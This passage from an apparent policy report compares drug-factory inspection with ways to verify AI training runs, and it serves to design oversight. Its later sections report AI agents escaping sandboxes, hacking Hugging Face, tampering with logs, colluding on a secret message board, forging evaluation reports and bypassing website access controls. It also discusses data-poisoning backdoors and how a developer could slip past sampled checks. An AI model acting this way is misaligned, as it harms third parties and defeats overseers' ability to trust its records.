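| Panexcell | Shifting ratios, 2019 | Same patterns in 11 more studies | Unknown |
| Synchron | Shifting ratios and matching curves, 2019 | Notebook listing the pairs | Unknown |
| Synapse Labs | Spanish inspection, 2023 | European review | Unknown |
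| Applied Therapeutics | Missing trial records, 2024 | FDA inspection | Unknown; caught before approval |
| Raptim | Near-identical results from different skin donors | For-cause inspections; FDA letter in 2025 | Unknown |

The table includes only frauds that were caught. A laboratory would not appear in it if its employees kept quiet, invented natural-looking curves and kept no list of swapped samples. We therefore cannot use the table to estimate what share of frauds regulators catch, or whether tips expose more of them than statistical checks do. It probably also overstates how often people who fabricate data leave written evidence.

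Evidence from medical journals suggests that much fabricated trial data could go undetected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of them. Those trials were not a random sample, and most were not drug applications, so the rate among studies that regulators see may be much lower. But reviewers who saw only a summary of the results would have had little chance of noticing the false data.

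## Which inspection mechanisms can be applied to AI training?

Inspectors found false signatures at Ranbaxy by checking a guards' gate log, and swapped samples at Synchron by finding matching blood curves. In both cases they compared the company's records with evidence its staff had not thought to falsify. An AI developer writes its own training logs, so an inspector would need similar comparisons. Some are already possible with ordinary software, but researchers have demonstrated others only on fairly small models or in the laboratory.

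| In drug inspection | In AI training | Possible now? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch record | Run record | Yes | What the developer claimed at the time |
| Retained samples | Stored data and checkpoints | Yes, if the developer pays for storage | Whether an old model has a newly discovered fault |
| Retesting a retained sample | Re-executing part of the run | On small and medium-sized models | Whether the recorded data and code produce the recorded model |
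| Comparing expected and actual yield | Accounting for all computing time | Roughly | Whether a large run is missing from the records |
| Keeping every test result | Logging every evaluation | Yes, on declared machines | Whether the developer reported only its best results |
| Change control | Approval and checking of fine-tuning | Yes | Whether the released model is the one that testers examined |
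| Quality unit | Department independent of the training team | Yes | Whether anyone else approved the run |
| Unannounced inspection | Access to live systems without notice | Only with the developer's cooperation | Whether the records match what the machines are doing |

### Run records

A drug factory fills in a checked copy of its master production record for every batch. A developer could keep a similar record for every training run. Before the run, staff would record the data, the code version, the settings and the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the program's "random" choices, such as the order of the data, so a second run with the same seed would repeat them. During the run, the program would add times, machines and checkpoints to the record. Staff would record and justify any departure from the plan, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, and a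 named person would approve each stage.

The data are too bulky to copy into the record, but the record can instead hold a hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore deposit the hash with a regulator without revealing the data. If the developer later hands over the data, the regulator can compute the hash again to check whether anything has changed.

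*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces such records automatically. An engineer submits the model, data and settings, and the system runs the training and signs a list of hashes. Anyone who receives one of the files can check it against the list. Having the system write the record instead of the engineer removes many chances for error.

The developer should deposit the hashes during the run, just as a factory operator should write down a weight at the balance. A developer that deposited them all at the end could first make up a cleaner record of the run. The log should also cover attempts to interfere with it. FDA guidance lists attempts to access a system, or to rename or delete a file, among the actions that audit trails track.

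A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the developer deposited the hash, but not that the file was genuine. A developer that trained on forbidden data could deposit the hash of a permitted dataset, and every later check would succeed.

### Stored data and checkpoints

A stored checkpoint never changes, and an inspector can test it as often as necessary, whereas a drug factory's retained tablets age and each chemical test uses some up. If somebody discovers a backdoor's trigger a year after a model's release, an inspector could try it on each stored checkpoint, find the first one that responds, and examine the data the developer trained on just before saving that checkpoint.

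This works only if the developer keeps a copy of the data, in the order the program used it. A list of web addresses is not enough, because pages change and disappear.

Storage is the main burden. A usable checkpoint contains both the parameters and the optimiser state, the running averages that the program uses to work out its next adjustment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reduces the burden by having the trainer deposit hashes of a batch of checkpoints, wait for a random draw, and delete every checkpoint that was not selected. In the paper's tests, this cut peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what it would otherwise have been. The remaining checkpoints are enough for a spot check, but nobody can go back to a deleted one when a new suspicion arises. Factories retain samples mainly to make such later checks possible.

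### Repeating part of a training run

An inspector can go further with a checkpoint than with a tablet and repeat the work that came after it. At each step of training, the program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the error. In the simplest method,

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Everything on the right-hand side follows from the old parameters, the data, the code and the settings, so anybody who has all four can repeat the step. A check of one segment, meaning the steps between two checkpoints, would go like this:

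1. The developer deposits hashes of its checkpoints and data.
2. The inspector picks a segment at random.
3. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the data for that segment, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.
4. The inspector loads the first checkpoint and runs the recorded code on the recorded data.
5. The inspector compares the resulting parameters with the developer's second checkpoint.

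Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the parameters moved:

error = distance from repeated end to recorded end ÷ distance from start to repeated end

If a segment moves the parameters by 5 units and the repeat ends 0.01 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.002. If the developer never ran the segment and submitted the first checkpoint twice, the error is 1.

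*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way for people to prove that they had trained a model themselves, for instance after somebody stole it. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier recomputes a selection of steps. Researchers later showed that attackers could forge the evidence used in some schemes of this kind.

In 2023 two papers adapted the idea for regulators. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory. The developer would then have to produce a training record that leads to those parameters. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) described ways to check such a record without repeating all of the training.

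One of Choi and colleagues' checks relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. If a developer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the model's error on those documents should drop more than its error on documents it has never seen. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, so an inspector can feasibly check every segment. But the inspector can only test documents the developer has declared. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment in an experiment, this test did not detect it, but repeating the segment's training did.

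They also propose deriving the seed from a hash of the training data. A developer that chose its own seed and data order could look for a combination that pushed the model in a particular direction. With the hash, changing even one character of the data would change the seed and reshuffle the data order. This would also restrict the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, in which a cheating trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The rule cannot work when the data do not exist in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts.

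### Rounding, and the price of an exact match

Running the same training segment on two different chips usually produces slightly different parameters, even if nobody cheats, because computers round after every addition. Suppose a chip keeps four significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 0.4. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

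*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why different hardware can produce different results. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some hardware rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different manufacturers' chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow.

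An inspector can allow for hardware differences by accepting a small mismatch in the gradients. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a customer who pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. They repeated honest training on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD, recorded how much the gradients differed, and set the limit at three times those differences. When they applied a limit from one dataset or chip to another, it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest training segments. They also simulated a cheat who knew the limit and tried to steer the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying just inside it, but the cheat never succeeded.

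That is encouraging, but the tolerance has to be tight. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, image models varied so much between honest repeats that one tolerance reached 0.84, so a repeat could miss by 84% of the distance travelled and still pass. One faked run passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although the trainer had carried out only 35 of a segment's 50 steps and invented the rest. Choi and colleagues warn that the small parameter changes that a tolerance would allow could be enough to insert a backdoor.

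The alternative is to make every machine round numbers in the same way, so that any difference counts as a violation. Donaghy and colleagues did this for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of random numbers, and published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. This made training so expensive that they used a tenth as much text as a comparable open model received, and their model does worse on standard benchmarks.

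*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, for training that uses very short, 4-bit numbers. Products of such short numbers can often be added without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The software checks for rounding as it runs and recomputes only the sums that might have involved it, although it handles some operations exactly from the start. In a 200-step test on a model with 8 billion parameters, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results.

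Exact repetition is easier when the inspector uses the same type of machine as the developer, arranged in the same way. Developers already want exact repetition for debugging, and *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in the industry.

| Approach | Results match on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode, in *DASH* | The same machines | Up to 37.9% lower speed |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia chips | Steps 12–61% longer at larger input sizes |
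| Fixed order for everything, Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | About 5 times the cost of normal training |
| Tolerance, Su and colleagues | No exact match needed | 14% more computing, including the checks |

The overhead of deterministic training is falling, although the figures are not directly comparable because the models and baselines differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes a deterministic training system with "minimal performance overhead". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have also made some reinforcement learning fully reproducible, so a run may still be checkable when the model learns from its own attempts. A large developer could probably make its runs repeatable on its own machines today, but repeating them on a regulator's machines, which would be different, would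 add more overhead.

A perfect match shows only that the declared data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. The segment will still match if the declared data contain doctored examples, so someone has to read the data to find them.

### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computing power as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. An inspector therefore has to check samples, as a laboratory does with vials.

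Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 50 of them, chosen at random, using about 5% of the compute that training took. If the developer falsified one segment, the inspector has a 5% chance of picking it. If the developer falsified twenty, the chance of picking at least one is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Falsified segments out of 1,000 | Chance that checking 50 finds one | Segments to check for a 95% chance |
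|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 20 | 64% | 138 |
| 100 | over 99% | 29 |

Sampling segments of a training run is a good way to catch a developer that faked much of the run, but it is likely to miss something inserted into a single segment. Such an insertion may be enough to plant a backdoor, since Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can suffice.

An inspector can choose some segments by looking for unusually large parameter changes between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found such a change when they added undeclared data to one segment, though a careful cheat could compensate by leaving out some of the declared data. As in clinical trials, statistical screening can miss fabricated figures that closely resemble genuine ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested programs that look for odd patterns in a run's reported statistics, and none could distinguish honest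 runs from ones padded with slightly altered copies of genuine figures. Repeating segments caught most of the padded runs.

The inspector must draw the segments to check after the developer has deposited the hashes for the whole run. If the inspector announces the selected segments as training proceeds, the developer will know when the last one has passed and can then train however it likes. Each segment of the run must also begin with exactly the checkpoint that ended the one before, and the last must end with the released model. Otherwise a developer could submit a run that passes inspection and release a different model.

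A low chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Su and colleagues have the trainer put down a deposit, which it loses if any sampled segment fails. If cheating is worth $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $19 million for cheating to lose money on average (0.95 × $1 million ÷ 0.05).

The inspector also needs enough hardware. A step that takes 10 seconds on 10,000 chips would take one equally fast chip about 28 hours, even if the model fitted into its memory. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment of training on its own cluster and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The inspector would then pick one of the shorter segments between checkpoints and ask the developer to divide it in the same way, until a segment was small enough to check independently.

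### Accounting for all computing time

All these checks cover runs that the developer has declared. To find an undeclared run, an inspector can look for computing that is unaccounted for, as a drug factory checks for missing powder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into accounting for everything that known data centres did and making sure there are no hidden ones.

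*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula:

computing done = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer's run records add up to only 7 × 10²⁴, nearly a third of the work is missing from the records, and the developer should have to explain the gap, as a factory must explain 12 missing kilograms of blend.

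Computing is much harder to measure than a drug factory's blend, which can be weighed to within a fraction of a percent. On the same machine, Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible software reached 6% of the chips' peak speed and ordinary software reached 41%, so an inspector who assumed the wrong program would misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of about seven. Chips also often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could blame slow software or repeated work for chip time spent on a secret run. Re-execution helps here too, because an inspector who repeats a segment on the same kind of machine learns how long it should take.

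When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills could serve the same purpose as Ranbaxy's gate log, since the billing department has its own reasons for counting hours correctly. When a developer owns its chips, the closest equivalent may be a record of their electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coil measured the current flowing into a chip. A program that had learned the current pattern of permitted work (idling and answering users) detected all 188 attempts to hide training within that work, typically within three seconds.

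It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many chips. The method also fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like. It distinguishes training from other work but does not distinguish between training runs, so it would not detect forbidden data in a declared run.

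Small jobs are easy to hide. Using 100 chips for a day takes 0.03% of the month's capacity in the example above, far less than the error in any estimate of utilisation. That much compute might be plenty for a fine-tuning run that adds a backdoor. The developer could also rent the chips elsewhere, much as a dishonest analyst can use an unlisted chromatograph. Catching this would require cloud companies to share information about their customers.

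For large runs, however, a full accounting of a data centre's computing could show that a forbidden run did not happen there, which no test of a model can show. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue a receipt for each job. The operator would need receipts that add up to the data centre's full capacity, with none from a forbidden run. This method depends on special hardware. A rougher accounting based on bills, meters and run records could begin sooner, but today it would reliably expose only a large discrepancy.

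### Evaluations that nobody reports

An AI developer can rerun an evaluation until a model passes, much as a drug laboratory can retest a weak batch until it passes. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same evaluation can give a different score each time.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in more than 20% of attempts, and the model's true rate is 25%. The model will still pass an evaluation of 40 attempts, with 8 successes or fewer, about 30% of the time. A developer that runs the evaluation up to five times and reports only a pass has an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7⁵). It can improve its chances further by trying several neighbouring checkpoints or rewording the prompts.

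The remedy used in drug laboratories needs no new technology. Staff write the evaluation plan, including the number of attempts, before they start. The server that holds the model logs every evaluation, and failed or interrupted ones stay in the record with an explanation. However, the log covers only declared machines, and an evaluation run elsewhere would use too little computing to show up in an accounting of chip time.

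The same difficulty affects training itself. Under the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer posts a complete plan before each run it wants verified, and the ledger records rejected runs as well as accepted ones. But the scheme lets the trainer do any number of private runs first, because nobody knows the right settings in advance. The drug laboratory's "trial injections" were also private runs. Banning private runs in AI would mean banning research, so an inspector would have to treat a clean record of official runs with some caution.

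An inspector who has the checkpoint can repeat the evaluation with more attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the model in the example would succeed about 250 times, give or take 14, which would make the violation clear. The inspector should use the same hardware and software as the developer if possible, because a different setup could change the result enough to make an honest developer look dishonest. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which one model's accuracy shifted by up to nine percentage points depending on the chips and on how many requests they processed together.

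Auditors who only repeat the published evaluations will not discover the ones a developer left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Change control for fine-tuning

Process validation carries over poorly to a training run that happens only once. Change control fits AI well because developers keep altering models after testing them. A developer might fine-tune a tested model to be more polite and unintentionally make it more willing to help with something dangerous. Under change control, an independent reviewer would have to approve the change, and testers would repeat the relevant evaluations before release.

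The simplest check is to compare hashes. If the hash of the model on the developer's servers differs from the hash of the model the testers examined, somebody has changed the model. Inspectors can do this today, provided they take the hash from the servers that answer users and not from a copy the developer supplies.

If the developer declares the change, re-execution can show whether it did only what it declared. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the original training, so an inspector may be able to repeat all of it instead of relying on a sample that could miss something. Fine-tuning often adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In that case, Su and colleagues require the other parameters to match the original exactly, since rounding error cannot explain a difference in parameters that were never adjusted.

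Developers may not want customers or inspectors to see a proprietary model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the developer deposits hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning. The customer later picks some of the model's layers and some training steps, and a protected area of a processor repeats only those computations and compares the results.

An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

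### An independent quality unit

A developer could immediately set up a quality unit to approve the plan for each run and review the run record and the evaluation log, with the power to stop a release. Its staff should not report to the head of training. A separate department should hold administrator rights over the logs, as one should in a drug laboratory.

Such a unit would probably be most useful for catching careless mistakes, such as test questions leaking into the training data. If the chief executive were determined to release a model, the unit would be as weak as its equivalent in a drug company.

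Outside auditors are more independent, but the company usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Staff may be more useful for reporting violations than for preventing them. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and interviews among their six ways of verifying an agreement, and note that both are relatively simple and have precedents. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

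### Unannounced access to live systems

An FDA inspector who arrives a day early may find workers backdating forms. An inspector of AI training would want to see which jobs are running, take a hash of the current checkpoint, and check that the jobs and the hash match the run record. This is technically possible now if the inspector has a read-only account and the developer's consent.

Surprise inspections are harder to carry out on computers than in factories, because an engineer can stop a job or swap a file in seconds. Even an inspector's request for a login at the front desk may give enough warning. Shavit's design tries to solve this by having each chip save a fingerprint of the model parameters it holds at random moments. He points out that a developer could load false parameters just before a scheduled save.

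Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to collect the fingerprints and look for tampering. Shavit calculated that for a company with 100,000 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. He estimated that covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites in 2021.

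Those numbers are manageable, but many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both built-in logging and external sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

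## Where does the comparison between drug manufacturing and AI training fail?

Even if an inspector could check every hash, repeat any segment of a training run and account for every hour of chip time, the public would learn less about an AI model from a clean result than it learns about a tablet from a clean factory inspection. Drug inspection relies on several properties of medicines that AI models lack, and better records would make up for only some of these differences.

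### No specification for a general-purpose model

A blood-pressure tablet has to contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose and break up in water within a set time. Much of GMP depends on having a specification like this. Without one, a factory could neither validate its process nor tell which test results to investigate. A general-purpose AI model may draft contracts, diagnose rashes and write computer programs. Nobody has written down what it should do in every case, so its developer would have no complete specification to validate the training process against.

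The AI Now Institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all of their possible harms in advance. It also points out that people disagree about what counts as efficacy in AI, whereas a trial can show whether a tablet lowers blood pressure.

One reply is that much of good manufacturing practice (GMP) does not refer to the product's specification. Consolidated Midland's drugs, for example, counted as adulterated because of how the firm handled them. AI developers also make narrow promises that an inspector can check, such as leaving certain data out of training or keeping a model's success rate at a dangerous task below 20%. Drug specifications have gaps too. The one for valsartan, for example, did not mention NDMA.

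But a narrow specification is riskier in AI, because training makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, including behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, whose task was to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. In the heparin case, somebody probably chose an adulterant that would pass the standard test, but AI training can produce a similar result without anyone intending it.

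Without a specification, no one can certify a general-purpose model the way a Qualified Person certifies a drug batch. An inspector who only checks whether the developer did what it promised has much less need for one.

### One run instead of many batches

A drug manufacturer validates a process by making repeated batches, but an AI developer may carry out its largest training run only once because a second would cost as much as the first. If we count each run as a success or a failure, the formula for contaminated vials shows that one success is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The table gives the highest failure rate at which there would still be a 5% chance that every run in a series succeeds.

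| Successful runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Repeating a training run with the same data, code and seed should produce the same model, so it would not show how much results vary. To measure that variation, the developer would have to change the seed or the order of the data and pay for a full new run each time.

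However, everyone who uses a released version of a model gets answers from identical copies of one file, usually on the provider's servers, and testers with access to that file can examine it for as long as they like. Drug manufacturers have to worry about variation between batches because next month's patients will take tablets made after this month's were tested. Variation between training runs becomes a problem only when the developer trains a new model in the same way and assumes that the old results still apply.

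Developers can also repeat smaller parts of the process. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe experiments on training faults such as deception out of a model. Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Drug companies similarly experiment on a small scale before making full-size batches. But a leading model can be far more than 4.7 times the size of a test model, so the developer would still be extrapolating.

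AI training also has an equivalent of watching for drift between batches, and it doesn't require a second run. OpenAI measured how often agents probed for hidden files, evaluation code and system settings at different points in one training run, and found that the rate rose as training went on. It made this measurement only after an incident, with a monitor it had improved using hindsight, so the same check during the run might have shown less.

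Because a developer trains the model only once, it cannot validate its process in the pharmaceutical sense. This is a less serious obstacle than it first appears, because inspectors can still learn a good deal about the one model that people will use.

### From the training record to the model's behaviour

Chemistry connects what goes into a reactor with what comes out, so Huahai's reviewers might have predicted that NDMA would form. But nobody can predict how a model will behave by reading the complete record of its training run.

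The researchers best placed to understand what happens inside models have scaled back their ambitions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because Anthropic needs explanations of misbehaviour now. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making better progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

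Even a full understanding of a finished model would be more like a very good laboratory analysis than a batch record. An inspector reading the training record would also need to know which data produced which behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026) show in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* how hard that is even for a developer's own researchers. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers and had picked up unwanted habits, such as getting confused about the date and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that show a habit and training again is often a surprisingly poor fix.

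Engels and Nanda traced both habits largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers. The habits disappeared when a different teacher answered certain small sets of prompts, but not when the same prompts were deleted. They still do not know which examples, or which features of them, pass the habits on.

A defender of inspection could answer that drug regulators do not derive a medicine's effects from its manufacturing records either. Trials in patients show what the medicine does, and GMP shows that the tablets on sale are the same as the ones in the trial. A matching hash shows that a deployed model is the same as the tested one, and does so more reliably than any factory could for its tablets. Engels and Nanda also identified the responsible ingredient by experiment without fully understanding how it worked, much as a process engineer finds the right blending time.

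Production records are valuable in a drug factory because they cover what tests miss, such as the vials that nobody opened. No entry in a training run's record gives comparable assurance about requests that nobody has tried. OpenAI had its own records when it investigated why its agents had misbehaved. It found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced complex cheating, but it could conclude only that this "may have contributed" to the misbehavior.

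### A few hundred documents

A factory's yield calculation would catch six kilograms of extra filler in a 200-kilogram blend. A far smaller share of training data may be enough to change a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest investigation of data poisoning, which means planting malicious documents in a model's training data.

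*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly changes with the model's size. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same share of the 200-kilogram blend would be about a third of a gram, or less than two tablets.

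Reading a random sample of the data would not help much. If all the documents were about the same length, an inspector would have to read nearly two million of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 250. A program can screen every document, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

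The backdoors in the poisoning experiments were simple and triggered only low-stakes behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The experiments do not show whether the number of poisoned samples needed would stay constant for a leading model or for more harmful behaviour.

Drug factories also face contaminants too small to weigh, such as microbes and traces of NDMA. They control some of these by checking incoming materials instead of searching the finished blend. A developer could likewise record where each document came from and quarantine new material until somebody approves it. This should work fairly well for fine-tuning data commissioned from known suppliers, but much less well for web text, which has millions of authors whom nobody can audit. Developers do have one advantage over factories. A laboratory can't test every tablet, but once somebody knows what a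 poisoned document looks like, a program can search for it in every document the developer kept.

These controls are a reasonable way for an honest developer to guard against outsiders, but they do not work against a dishonest developer, which can approve its own poisoned documents. It could hide them in one segment of a training run that an inspector will probably never pick. It could also use a kind of backdoor that no efficient test can detect, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved is possible for simple models.

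### Fewer traces and fewer witnesses

Fraud may be harder to detect at an AI developer than at a drug company. Intas's shredded documents filled plastic bags on a truck, and Ranbaxy kept hundreds of samples in refrigerators where inspectors could count them. Fraud on that scale also requires many people. French inspectors alleged that at least ten had taken part at GVK, any of whom could have reported it. An AI developer's records are computer files, so one person with administrator rights might alter a log in seconds and leave no physical evidence.

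AI agents are also taking over work that people used to do, which removes possible witnesses. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents searched the literature, proposed a way of training the model, carried it out and measured the result. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, came up with methods that did worse than the agents' best. A company that wanted to train on forbidden data could give the job to agents and tell very few employees, so someone like Thakur might never hear of it.

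Agents can falsify records without being told to. Greenblatt (2026), who helped to investigate OpenAI's agents from outside the company, reports that some tried to tamper with logs while attempting to cheat on a test. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October in which an automated grader, a model that OpenAI uses to judge other models' work, tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. This would be like an analyst in a drug company's quality unit forging results without any manager asking for it. An inspector who looks only for people with a motive to lie would miss records that a model had falsified on its own.

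Still, electronic evidence has often been the most damaging kind. Able's chromatography software still held the failing runs that staff had replaced on paper, and Semler's list of swapped samples was a spreadsheet. AI agents leave even more evidence because they usually write out their reasoning as they work, a record no drug inspector has ever had from a forger. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" but might still reach the goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and used messages and transcripts to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat through a secret message board. Depositing hashes of such files outside the company would also make the files hard to rewrite later.

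This evidence may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The developer also owns the transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

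The loss of physical traces is not yet a serious problem, because the digital ones are so rich. The loss of witnesses is more serious. Tips from employees exposed Ranbaxy and Cetero, and logs can't replace an employee who decides to write to a regulator.

### Harm before release

The FDA's control over a drug depends on the company's need to market it. Tablets sit in a warehouse, where they cannot hurt a patient, until the quality unit releases the batch. An AI model, however, can hurt people outside the company while its developer is still training or testing it.

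In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was "never intended for public release".

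| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and the internet without permission |
| 5 July | The security team responds to a system failure; the leaders of the response are unaware of the message board |
| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents regain internet access |
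| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, so the incident was not isolated. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

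An approval process like the FDA's would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model and so would not have applied for approval. Rules for developers can also fail to cover unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting requirements may not cover the model that did most of the damage.

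But some drug regulation applies before a product is sold. Good clinical practice (GCP) protects people who take a medicine before it is approved, and a manufacturer must investigate an unexplained discrepancy in a batch whether or not the batch has shipped. The team at OpenAI saw an unexplained discrepancy in late May. A rule like the FDA's would have required someone to write it up, look for the cause and check which other runs it affected. The attack on Hugging Face came six weeks later, and OpenAI accepts that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

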